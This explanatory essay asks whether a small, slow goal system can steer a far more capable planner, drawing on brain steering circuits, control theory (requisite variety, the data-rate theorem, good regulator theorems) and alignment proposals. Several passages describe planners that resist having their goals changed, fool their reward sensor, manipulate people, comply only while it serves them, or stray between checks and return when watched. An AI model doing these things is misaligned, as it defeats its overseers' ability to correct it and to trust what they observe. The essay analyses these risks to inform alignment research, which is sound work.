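# Can a small, slow goal system keep steering a much larger planner?

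## The question and the terms it needs

Many systems that pursue goals, including brains and AI programs, have one part that holds the goals and another that works out how to reach them. For example, when a hungry person plans a dinner party, the hunger starts in small circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, which respond to the body's energy stores and to the taste and smell of food. The cortex, the brain's large folded outer layer, supplies the knowledge that Saturday suits everyone, that one guest cannot eat nuts, and that cooking for an hour while hungry leads to a better meal than eating the crackers in the cupboard.

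The hunger circuits could not do this planning. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, lists soy sauce, debt and popularity among the concepts that the innate part of the brain cannot access unless some further mechanism ties them to a signal it can register. Yet the planning happens because of hunger and a liking for company, which is also partly innate, and the host usually ends up eating.

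The *goal system* is the part that holds the values or targets and signals how well they are being met. The *planner* is the larger part that models the world, searches for plans and acts. *Steering* means making the planner's behaviour follow the goal system's targets, including when those targets change. The *capability gap* is how much better the planner is than the goal system at the tasks in question, and it is enormous for the task of choosing a menu. The question is whether the goal system can keep steering the planner despite such a gap, and under what conditions.

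In everyday speech, people also use "goal" for things the planner forms, such as "have six people to dinner on Saturday." The goal system's targets here are food and company, and the dinner is a plan for getting them. Byrnes treats "I want to get out of debt" in the same way, as the product of innate drives working together with learned content.

### Some terms from machine learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numbers called *rewards* that rate the results, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A reward often arrives long after the action that led to it, so the program learns to maximise a total over time, commonly r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

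A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in the current situation, usually stored in a neural network. Reward works by changing the policy, so a policy that has stopped learning no longer responds to reward. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses it to illustrate a tiny goal system, a check for checkmate that returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. If the two numbers are reversed after training has ended, the network will keep rating positions by the old rule until it is retrained.

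A *world model* is the planner's learned picture of how things are and what follows from what. A host uses one to predict that Thursday's fish will spoil before Sunday. Some programs have no separate world model and go straight from situation to action.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more selective set of examples or rewards. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then fine-tune it to follow instructions.

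### Four ways to be small

A goal system can be small in several senses, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

The goal system may have few parts, such as neurons, lines of code, or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Byrnes estimates that the innate, steering part of the human brain makes up less than a tenth of its volume. The goal system may also send little information. AlphaZero made dozens of moves in a chess game, but the result was a win, loss, or draw, which carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. The goal system may act infrequently, like a board of directors that meets four times a year. Or it may have no representation of most of the things the planner reasons about.

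A goal system's size and speed can vary independently. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob high in the field of view, often a diving bird, and triggers running. The circuit has few parts and no concept of a hawk, but it acts at once. A company board that meets quarterly is the reverse. Its members may understand the business as well as the managers do, and they can send a hundred pages of instructions, but the managers will not hear from them again until the next quarter.

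Even "few parts" is ambiguous, since it can mean few neurons or few types of neuron. Chen and Macosko compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of distinct cell types there. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types. They propose that the learning regions grow by copying one unit many times, whereas the steering regions need specialised hardware for each job (swallowing alone requires coordinating dozens of muscles with breathing). If that is right, the brain's goal system has relatively few neurons but needs a long specification.

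A signal that carries little information can still have a large influence. Seth Herd worked on neural network models of brain function for about 23 years before turning to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), he contrasts reward, which is a single number, with the detailed record of events that a system learning by prediction can compare with its expectations. A planner can get most of its knowledge from prediction, so the goal system only has to supply preferences. Herd believes that the cortex and the regions beneath it divide the work roughly this way, and that most neuroscientists would agree, though he has no poll to confirm this.

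Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, still worries about how narrow the channel is. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he estimates that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. His estimate counts each token as one bit, but a token usually carries several. Even after correcting for this, human output would be far slower than the terabits per second he expects of machines.

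How much harm a goal system's lack of understanding does depends on the target. AlphaZero's checkmate test contains no strategy and needs none, because checkmate is the whole target and the test recognises it without error. Problems arise when the target involves things the goal system cannot represent. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. These humans build bridges and organise defence, which ants have concepts for, but they never do science, because no ant concept calls for it. Conitzer worries that human concepts may be just as inadequate for guiding a superintelligent AI.

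A goal system can sometimes use the planner's understanding. One example is in a language-model agent, which is a language model that a surrounding program prompts repeatedly until it has completed a task. *Steering systems* describes agents in which some prompts, usually the user's, specify the outcome and others specify the methods for reaching it. The goal system may then be a single sentence, given once, yet it still refers to rich concepts because the planner has already learned what its words mean.

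### Three tests of steering

Agreement between the planner and the goal system is weak evidence of steering, because a planner whose habits happen to suit the goal system will look well steered anyway. Three tests give stronger evidence.

The *change test* alters the goal system to see whether behaviour changes with it. Suppose the host eats a large late lunch. The host is then less hungry and should be less keen to cook. If the party goes ahead anyway, the host may also want company, so a fair test has to alter the target that is driving the behaviour. Puberty is a natural version of this test. Chen and Macosko note that it shifts the relative strength of innate drives, and adolescents' plans shift too. The test is harder for a capable AI system to pass, because a planner pursuing one goal has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that goal, since it would then no longer work to achieve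 it. Herd discusses this difficulty in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). A system whose goal is to follow its principal's instructions should stop when told to, but this does not help if the principal can no longer give the instruction.

The *conflict test* is to find cases where the goal system and the planner favor different actions, and see which one prevails. Suppose our host, now on a diet, finds the leftover cake at midnight. According to *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the outcome depends on hard-coded rules and on whether the planning module or the lower instincts have been more successfully reinforced in the past, though the post adds that this account may not be true. Such cases are easy to misread because the competing motives may both come from the goal system. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding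 and curiosity as innate drives alongside hunger, so a host who leaves the cake alone to keep friends' good opinion may be following one drive against another.

The *growth test* enlarges the planner while keeping the goal system fixed. Human evolution is an imperfect example. Our ancestors' cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, but evolution could also have modified the steering regions during that time. Childhood is a closer match, because the cortex learns language, arithmetic and table manners while the innate circuits change much less, at least until puberty. Machine-learning researchers can run a cleaner test by training increasingly large planners under the same unchanging supervisor.

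### Cooperative, indifferent and opposed planners

How a planner does on these tests depends on what it is disposed to do as well as on how capable it is.

A *cooperative planner* is one built to follow the goal system. Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes something like this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system learns by prediction what people tend to mean by what they say, and its engineers then set its steering part so that the system acts on that meaning.

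An *indifferent planner* only maximises the signal it receives. It does not favour feeding the body over fooling the sensor if both produce the same signal. Taking a pill to quiet hunger is an example of fooling the sensor. Byrnes expects this problem in future AI systems whose competence comes from reinforcement learning, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that they would treat people as a resource to manipulate and exploit. He excludes today's language models because he thinks their competence comes largely from imitation.

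An *opposed planner* has rival goals of its own, and may comply for just as long as compliance serves them.

A weak planner of any of these kinds may behave well. An indifferent planner that cannot tamper with its signal has to earn it honestly, and an opposed planner that cannot succeed gains nothing by resisting. Good behaviour from a weak planner is therefore poor evidence about a strong one, which is why the growth test matters so much. Even a cooperative planner may be steered badly, as with Conitzer's humans, who were willing to help the ants.

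### Where the question comes from

In 2017 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued that the alignment problem had already been solved once, in the human brain. On this account, the cortex began as a tool under the strict control of an older "monkey brain". Extra intelligence helped the animal only if it served the drives the animal already had, so capability and alignment had to increase together. Willpower came later, giving the cortex some freedom once it had proved useful. The same argument also gave grounds for pessimism. People pay for a gym course in advance so that reluctance won't keep them from going, and they turn dull work into a game. Both tricks resemble what one might fear from a clever AI under human supervision.

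Musk gave a blunter version in 2019. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he said that the cortex spends its time trying to make the limbic system happy, and so "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". The limbic system is a traditional name for a group of brain structures involved in emotion and drives. Musk saw room for optimism because, if two such unequal layers work well together, a digital superintelligence might join them as a third. Byrnes describes a related division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, but leaves out the "old brain, new brain" anatomy that often goes with it, which he regards as discredited because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both parts.

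Musk's main example is sex without procreation, in which the cortex satisfies the sex drive but the reproduction for which evolution favoured that drive doesn't happen. Whether this is a failure of alignment depends on what counts as the master. It is a failure if the master is evolution, but by the definitions above the goal system is the drive, so the steering has worked.

Herd based an engineering proposal on the same division. He suggests aligning the steering part, which should be simpler than aligning the whole system. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* proposes that developers let a system learn whatever concepts it can and then select its goal from among them. Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. Examples might work, but the alien might also infer something subtly different, such as charity with a negative connotation. Someone who could read its mind could instead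 signal "that!" when it was thinking of kindness. With a language-model agent, a developer can select the goal in plain words. Herd grants that people could select badly, and that the meaning of a selected concept may drift as the network continues to learn. On his author page, he judges that people can probably build and align language-model agents up to about human levels of autonomy and competence, after which "it gets really dicey".

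The hope is that the brain is an existence proof, since in billions of people a simple part already directs a far more capable one. Berg (2021), in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, reasoned that an understanding of the brain should include a recipe for a general intelligence at least as aligned with our values as a typical human brain. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has been encouraged by a baby's control over its more intelligent mother. Byrnes turns the hope into a concrete problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he supposes that somebody has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and now wants to know what code to write for the reward function.

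A clever enough planner might outwit the simple goal system that is meant to steer it. The Asterisk essay itself concedes that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to fit the two parts of the brain to each other, because animals in which they fitted badly were less likely to survive and reproduce. Engineers have much less time and no record of how evolution did it.

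## How much a controller must know and how often it must act

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping something near a target by measuring it and acting on it. For decades it has dealt with small parts that steer large ones. Engineers call the thing being controlled the *plant* and the part that controls it the *controller*. A thermostat is a controller with one switch, and its plant is a whole house. If the goal system is a controller, its plant is the planner, along with whatever the planner is doing in the world. The theory gives exact minimums for how much a controller must know and how often it must act, but these are derived by assuming plants much simpler than a cortex or a language model.

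### Counting disturbances and responses

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), found one such limit by counting. Suppose the weather will warm a greenhouse by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and the controller can cool it by the same amounts. The table shows how many degrees above target the greenhouse ends up.

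| Warming | Cool by 0 | Cool by 1 | Cool by 2 | Cool by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A controller with all four responses can match its response to the weather and always end at 0. A controller that can only cool by 0 or by 2 has to use the same response for different amounts of warming. Because no column contains the same number twice, these lead to different temperatures, so at best the controller ends at either 0 or 1. With a single response, all four outcomes can occur.

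Ashby called the number of possibilities *variety*. In bits, variety is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so four disturbances have 2 bits, two responses have 1 bit, and at least 1 bit of variation must remain in the outcome. The online encyclopedia entry Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the variables that matter. K is the variety that the plant absorbs without the controller's help. If thick walls turned a warming of 1 into 0 and a warming of 3 into 2, K would be 1 bit, and the controller with two responses could hold the greenhouse at its target. The controller also has to tell the disturbances apart, so four responses are no better than two if the sensor can only distinguish a cool day from a warm one.

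Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law of requisite variety is a limited tautology rather than a general law, and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The first objection seems right, because the result follows by counting once no column repeats an outcome, and it need not hold for a plant whose columns do repeat outcomes. But a tautology can still be useful to someone who has checked that its condition holds.

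The law's limit applies to the goal system and the planner combined, so a small goal system can rely on the planner's variety of responses, as long as the planner uses them to serve the goal system's target. When the fishmonger is closed and a guest turns out to be vegetarian, the host's hunger circuits have no response to either problem, but the cortex has several. The goal system itself may need to supply only a little variety. Choosing among sixteen targets takes 4 bits, however many plans would serve each target.

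### How fast information must arrive

Ashby's table leaves out time, and with it the fact that some errors grow until something corrects them. A broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it has already tipped. The standard way to describe such a plant is the linear equation

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

where xₖ is a list of numbers giving the plant's deviation from its target at step k, uₖ is the controller's correction, and wₖ is an outside disturbance. The matrix A turns the present deviation into the next one, and B describes how corrections act on the plant. Most such plants have *modes*, patterns of deviation that A multiplies by a fixed factor λ at every step. (If λ is a complex number the pattern also oscillates, and its size |λ| gives the growth.) A mode with |λ| above 1 grows if left alone and is called unstable, while one with |λ| below 1 dies away.

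The *data-rate theorem* gives the least information that a controller needs to keep such a plant from running away:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the modes with |λᵢ| > 1

R is the average number of bits per step that the controller receives from the sensors. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions of the data-rate theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy plants.

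Lecture notes from Caltech explain the proof by tracking the volume of the region where the plant's state could be. The unstable modes stretch that region at every step, and each message shrinks it by ruling out part of it. A message of R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so the region shrinks over time only if 2ᴿ exceeds the product of the unstable growth factors. Taking logarithms gives the theorem. The notes add that the bound is tight, since any rate above it is enough, and that the rate only has to hold as a long-term average.

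The sum leaves out stable modes because uncertainty about them shrinks without any measurement. A deviation that halves at every step is below a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. A plant with one mode at 1.1 and ten thousand modes below 1 therefore needs exactly as much information as a plant with the 1.1 mode alone. This is encouraging for small goal systems, because the information they need depends on how many ways the planner's behaviour drifts from the target and how fast, rather than on the planner's size.

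For that single mode with λ = 1.1, the controller needs more than log₂ 1.1 (about 0.14) bits per step, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every seven steps. If the controller knows that the error lies in an interval of length 1, then after seven steps the interval has grown to 1.1⁷, or about 1.95. One bit is enough to identify which half contains the error, which cuts the interval to about 0.97. Each further round of seven steps and one bit shrinks it a little more.

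Suppose the controller acts only once every 50 steps. The average rate is the same, so each action needs about 50 × 0.1375, or 6.9, bits. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) states a similar condition for sampled systems: the number of available symbols must exceed the growth between samples. Here the growth is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so the controller needs at least 118 different messages, and seven bits provide 128.

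A slow controller needs no more information in total, but it has to tolerate much larger errors. A one-centimetre deviation grows to 1.17 metres before it is corrected. Disturbances also accumulate, so if the same small push is repeated at every step, the error is about 9.5 times the push after seven steps. A balanced broom would fall well before 50 steps, when the error is over 1,100 times the push.

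The theorem also assumes that the controller is small only in how few bits it receives. It knows A and B exactly, remembers what it has received, and can do any calculation. If the controller uses a growth factor of 1.1 when the true one is 1.15, errors grow by a factor of about 1,080 in 50 steps, and seven bits are too few. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) covers plants whose parameters the controller knows only to within a margin. It gives a necessary rate and a sufficient rate instead of one exact threshold. A better way of dividing the range of measurements into messages lowers the sufficient rate.

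Something must also turn the plant's state into those few bits. In the theorem, an encoder observes the state and describes it in a code the controller understands. A goal system that cannot represent debt or popularity does not automatically have such an encoder. Seven bits about a plan are useful only if they describe the part that matters, and choosing them may take a good deal of understanding.

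Brains and neural networks are also nonlinear, so doubling a deviation need not double its effect. For noise-free nonlinear plants, *Invariance Properties* reports that the same sum, computed from a linear approximation around the target, gives the smallest rate that will hold the plant there. This result does not cover bringing the plant back to the target from anywhere, which is a different problem. Long gaps between corrections are therefore riskier than the linear example suggests, because an error that has grown 117 times may have left the region where the approximation is accurate.

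### Slow outer loops and fast inner loops

Engineers often compensate for a slow controller by putting a fast one beneath it. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, describes *cascade control* as an outer loop that regulates the variable of interest by choosing a target, or *set-point*, for an inner loop. The inner loop corrects for disturbances in its own part of the system before they spread.

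The textbook section *cascade control* uses the example of an industrial dryer. The outer controller controls the temperature at the top of the dryer, which changes slowly. It does this by setting a target for the inner controller, which controls the air entering at the bottom. If the incoming air turns cold and the inner controller corrects it well, the change never shows up in the outer controller's measurements. The outer controller then needs no response to cold air because, in Ashby's terms, the inner loop has absorbed that variety.

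The arrangement fails if the inner loop is slower than the outer loop. Suppose the outer loop's target is ten degrees above the present temperature, and once a minute it moves the set-point by the remaining error. If the inner loop reaches its set-point within the minute, one adjustment is enough. If it covers only a fifth of the distance in that time, the outer loop keeps raising the set-point to correct errors that the inner loop is already removing. The set-point climbs to 24 degrees above the starting temperature, and the room overshoots its target, reaching nearly 15 degrees above the start before it begins to cool.

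Practitioners agree that the inner loop must be faster than the outer loop, but disagree about how much faster. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* gives three times as sufficient, Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) recommends four or more, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Five Rules* specifies five. These are rules of thumb for industrial processes, and we should not expect the same number to hold for a brain. Control Global adds that if the inner loop is slow, engineers must stop the outer loop from changing the set-point faster than the inner loop can follow. NPTEL's *Module 5 : Other control strategies* recommends tuning the inner loop first, then designing the outer loop around the tuned inner loop's behavior.

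A slow goal system above a fast planner is thus the normal arrangement, and some AI systems copy it by having one part set subgoals at long intervals for another. How slow the outer loop can be depends on which errors the inner loop leaves uncorrected. If the inner loop can measure and correct a mode that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the outer loop doesn't have to, but it must still correct any drift that only it can detect. If that drift grows by 0.1 per cent per step, 50 steps add about 5 per cent to it, and the long interval hardly matters. At 10 per cent per step, the drift grows by the same factor of 117 as before. A company's managers can handle a late delivery between board meetings, but if their idea of what the company is for drifts, the board may be the only body that would notice.

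### Does a good controller need a model of its plant?

A controller that waits for an error before acting always lets some error through. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. If ice-cold air streams past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has detected the cold air. Acting on causes seems to require some knowledge of their effects. The paper's title goes further and claims that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If that were true without qualification, a goal system too small to model its planner could not regulate it well.

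The theorem itself is narrower. It concerns a plant with states S, a regulator (Ashby's word for a controller) with responses R, and outcomes Z, where each pair of a state and a response fixes the outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy follows a fixed rule, h, that assigns one response to each state.

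The proof is short. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not the best. The best regulator can therefore vary only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always giving one of them. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators are not models in their sense, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

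John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a "model" here is only a rule from states to responses, so a regulator that copied its input straight to its output would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the plant's state perfectly. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* argues that a real model makes predictions that represent things in the plant and that an agent can use, and that the theorem is no evidence that regulators need one. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a greenhouse that always stays at 60 degrees has zero entropy even if its tomatoes die at that temperature. This is a serious gap for a theory of steering, since a goal system's purpose is to supply the target.

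Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator must keep a model. The regulator sees some information and stores a summary of it, M. Further information then determines which of many problems it has to solve, and it must choose well using only M and the new information. If the regulator has reason to store as little as possible and the possible problems are varied enough, the best M contains only the probabilities of the plant's states given the first information. These conditions fit the planner, because a host's knowledge of the guests has to serve for menus, seating and conversation, but they don't fit AlphaZero's checkmate test, which faces the same problem every time. A regulator needs a model because of the variety of questions it may have to answer, and a goal system with one fixed target may have very few.

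*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the entropy version to a regulator that sees only part of its surroundings. It finds that a good regulator behaves as though it had worked out the probabilities of the plant's states, but the post states that this implies nothing about the regulator's internal structure. A reader comments that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature the user sets "without modelling or learning anything."

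*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that every good regulator, even a thermostat, has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one. The paper starts with a set of good states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if some collection of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the good set and the pair, once in that collection, never leaves it. An observer can then read each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the collection pairs with that internal state. By the theorem, these beliefs always update consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

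This generality allows the model to be trivial. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has one internal state and so one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. A detective's beliefs, in contrast, change with every clue. Most regulators fall between the two, and a thermostat is presumably nearer the doorstop.

Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of outside influences must contain a model of whatever produces them. The model can be very small. To cancel a constant push completely, such as a steady wind, a controller needs only one stored number as its model, a running total of past errors, which keeps supplying a steady counter-push after the error has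 reached zero. None of these theorems shows that a goal system must contain anything like its planner's picture of the world, or that a goal system without such a picture will steer well.

### A plant that does not fight back

All these results concern plants whose dynamics do not depend on who is controlling them. Conant and Ashby's proof gives the plant's states fixed probabilities, which they relax only to let the probabilities change slowly, although they call the plant the regulator's "opponent". The data-rate theorem likewise fixes A in advance. Some of the newer results are stronger, such as *Input-to-state stabilization*, which allows any bounded disturbance. Even a malicious disturbance could therefore do only limited damage, provided it entered through the disturbance term and did not alter the equation, the sensor or the encoder.

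A capable planner might exploit gaps in what its controller can do or observe. Suppose the greenhouse controller can only cool by 0 or 2, and the weather is replaced by an opponent that knows this and wants the greenhouse off target. The opponent can choose a warming of 1 or 3 every day, and no response will then bring the temperature to 0. With ordinary weather, chance determined the bit of variation that the controller could not remove, but here the opponent chooses it. Similarly, a planner that knows its controller checks only every fiftieth step can stray for 49 steps and return for the fiftieth.

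An indifferent planner may also fool the sensor, without any hostility, if that is the easiest way to raise the sensor's signal. The growth factors and the number of bits would not reveal this, because both describe a plant whose sensor is still accurate. The limits are therefore most useful for a cooperative planner, whose errors are unintended drift. For an indifferent or hostile planner, they give at best a minimum, and a controller that meets it may still fail to steer the planner.

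## How the hypothalamus and brainstem direct the cortex

The data-rate theorem assumes an encoder that turns the plant's state into a few bits the controller can use. If the hypothalamus and brainstem are the controller, their encoder has the hard job of turning a thought about next week's birthday cake into something that a salivation circuit can respond to. Much of Byrnes's account of motivation is a proposal about what does this encoding. He presents it as what he currently believes and adds that neuroscientists never have a consensus.

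### Volumes and neuron counts

The *striatum*, which lies beneath the cortex, helps to select actions, and the *cerebellum*, at the back of the head, is best known for helping to coordinate movement. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in 2026), Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum together make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures make up the rest.

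Neurons are distributed differently. The usual figure for the whole human brain is 86 billion, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* assigns 16 billion of them, or 19 per cent, to the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum is much smaller than the cortex but has far more neurons, including about 50 billion tiny granule cells. The 86 billion total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains, which is consistent with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he found, of five women's brains, gave a range of 61 to 73 billion.

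Counts for the goal system alone are harder to find. *All brains are made of this* compares 27 species, but its data divide the brain into cortex, cerebellum and "rest of brain". The last category includes the hypothalamus, brainstem and striatum, so it mixes part of the goal system with part of the planner.

The planner's share of the brain varies widely between species. Byrnes puts the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, at 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 45 in crocodiles, 79 in chimpanzees and 87 in humans. The ratio of telencephalon to the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, is about 0.3 in frogs and nearly 7 in humans. Evolution also changed the hypothalamus and brainstem over the same period, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enlarging the planner. It does show that brains can work with very different proportions of telencephalon.

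### An evolved part and a learned part

Byrnes divides the brain by how its parts become useful. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up the planner, *learn from scratch*. He means that their output is at first no more helpful to the animal than random output, and improves only through learning during the animal's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up the goal system, work from birth because the genome specifies their circuits.

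The distinction between the learned and innate parts of the brain differs from the one between nature and nurture, because the genome still sets the learned part's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, and because an animal can learn how to reach an instinctive goal. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird tries out sounds until it finds some that its brainstem rewards.

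Some evidence suggests that the cortex starts out useless. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Studies of slightly older babies are harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. The areas of cortex that handle vision, language and planning also look broadly alike, which would make sense if they all applied one general learning method to different inputs.

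Byrnes particularly emphasizes the cerebellum's granule cells, whose fine connections seem to be partly random. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits). Even if all of it were used to specify the connections of the 50 billion granule cells, there would be less than a sixth of a bit for each cell. If the connections are random, later cells can use them only by learning which combinations happen to be informative.

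The genome argument rules out a separate blueprint for each cell, but not a short rule that builds the same useful circuit over and over. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to disagree, because they hold that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. Other researchers speak of evolution "pretraining" the cortex, much as developers train a language model before they fine-tune it. Byrnes mainly replies that he has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of psychology and neuroscience that fit it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since he proposed the explanations and also judges how satisfying they are.

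The dispute matters for steering because if every cortex came with a concept of food in the same place, the genome could wire the hypothalamus directly to it. There would then be less need for a mechanism to translate between the goal system and the cortex.

The border between the learned and evolved sides is also uncertain. Byrnes originally put the whole telencephalon on the learned side, but in 2024 he moved part of it, the pallidum, to the evolved side. A circuit can change with experience and still belong on the evolved side. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive through a change in the hypothalamus, but this is more like a counter in a computer program than like learning a language. To tell the two apart, Byrnes asks whether a larger version of the circuit would work better after training. A larger cortex probably would, but it is hard to say what a larger counter would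 mean. Curiosity is harder to classify, because a drive to seek surprises has to use signals from the cortex about what was surprising. Byrnes grants that assigning a connection between the two sides to either one is somewhat arbitrary.

The two-part account also sounds like the *triune brain*, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, evolution added a limbic system on top of a "lizard brain", and then a neocortex on top of both. The triune theory gets the evolutionary history wrong, and it also divides the brain differently. It groups the striatum with the brainstem, and the hypothalamus with the hippocampus, a memory structure, while Byrnes separates both pairs. Chen and Macosko respond to the comparison by saying that they divide the brain by computation, and they point out that even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body.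 Their answer seems sufficient, because the account needs one part that learns and one that supplies goals, regardless of which evolved first.

### How learned predictors translate thoughts

The goal system gets its own sensory input. Signals from the tongue go to the cortex and also, separately, to a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Visual signals likewise go to both the visual cortex and a region of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. The neuroscientist David Linden regards this duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks it is necessary. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise diving birds, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, which means it cannot connect them to the circuit for running away. The genome can wire up a crude innate detector because that detector is always in the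 same place.

With these senses and its signals from the body, the goal system can trigger reflexes and compute rewards by itself. But it cannot respond directly to a plan. The thought of ordering a cake, for example, produces no taste for the goal system to detect. The thought is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and that pattern differs from one brain to the next.

Byrnes proposes that a bank of small learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, bridges the gap. He calls them "Thought Assessors" and places them mostly in the striatum and amygdala. One predicts salivation, another goosebumps, and another the release of cortisol, a stress hormone. The most important for planning predicts *valence*, the brain's overall signal of how good or bad the current thought is. Each predictor works in the same way:

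1. It receives activity from the cortex, including the activity that represents concepts and plans.
2. It produces a guess about what one particular goal-system signal will be a fraction of a second later.
3. The goal system sends back the actual signal.
4. The predictor adjusts its connections to make the error smaller next time.

A predictor only has to learn that a certain pattern in the cortex tends to come just before a strong signal from the medulla; it doesn't need a definition of cake. The predictors' guesses form a kind of scorecard with the same entries in every brain, and the genome can specify how innate circuits respond to each entry. The encoder is on the planner's side, where it has access to the planner's concepts, but the goal system supplies its training labels.

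A prediction that covers only the next fraction of a second would be of little use for something as distant as a birthday. Byrnes proposes that when the goal system has no evidence of its own, it copies the predictor's guess and sends it back as the correct answer. A steady guess then produces no error. If the guess changes because something new has come to mind, the newer guess corrects the older one. When real evidence arrives, such as a taste or a pain, the goal system overrides the guess. Over time the predictor learns to anticipate the next override, even if it is far off.

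Byrnes gives the example of going upstairs for a sweater. For thirty seconds the person gets no warmth, and only the predictor's positive prediction keeps them climbing. When they put the sweater on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch confirm the prediction. A single success can link the idea "I'm getting my sweater" to the reward, because the idea is present both at the bottom of the stairs and when the person puts the sweater on.

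Copying means the goal system doesn't have to understand the plan, but it also means the planner's predictions are checked only against themselves until the next override. An error can therefore last a long time. The psychiatrist David Burns recalls that, as a schoolboy afraid of heights, he stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder because his drama teacher told him to. He was terrified for well over ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes thinks the fear predictors kept receiving their own output as confirmation until the brainstem detected that the alarm had gone on too long with nothing happening and overrode it. The story fits his model well, but a single anecdote would fit many other models too.

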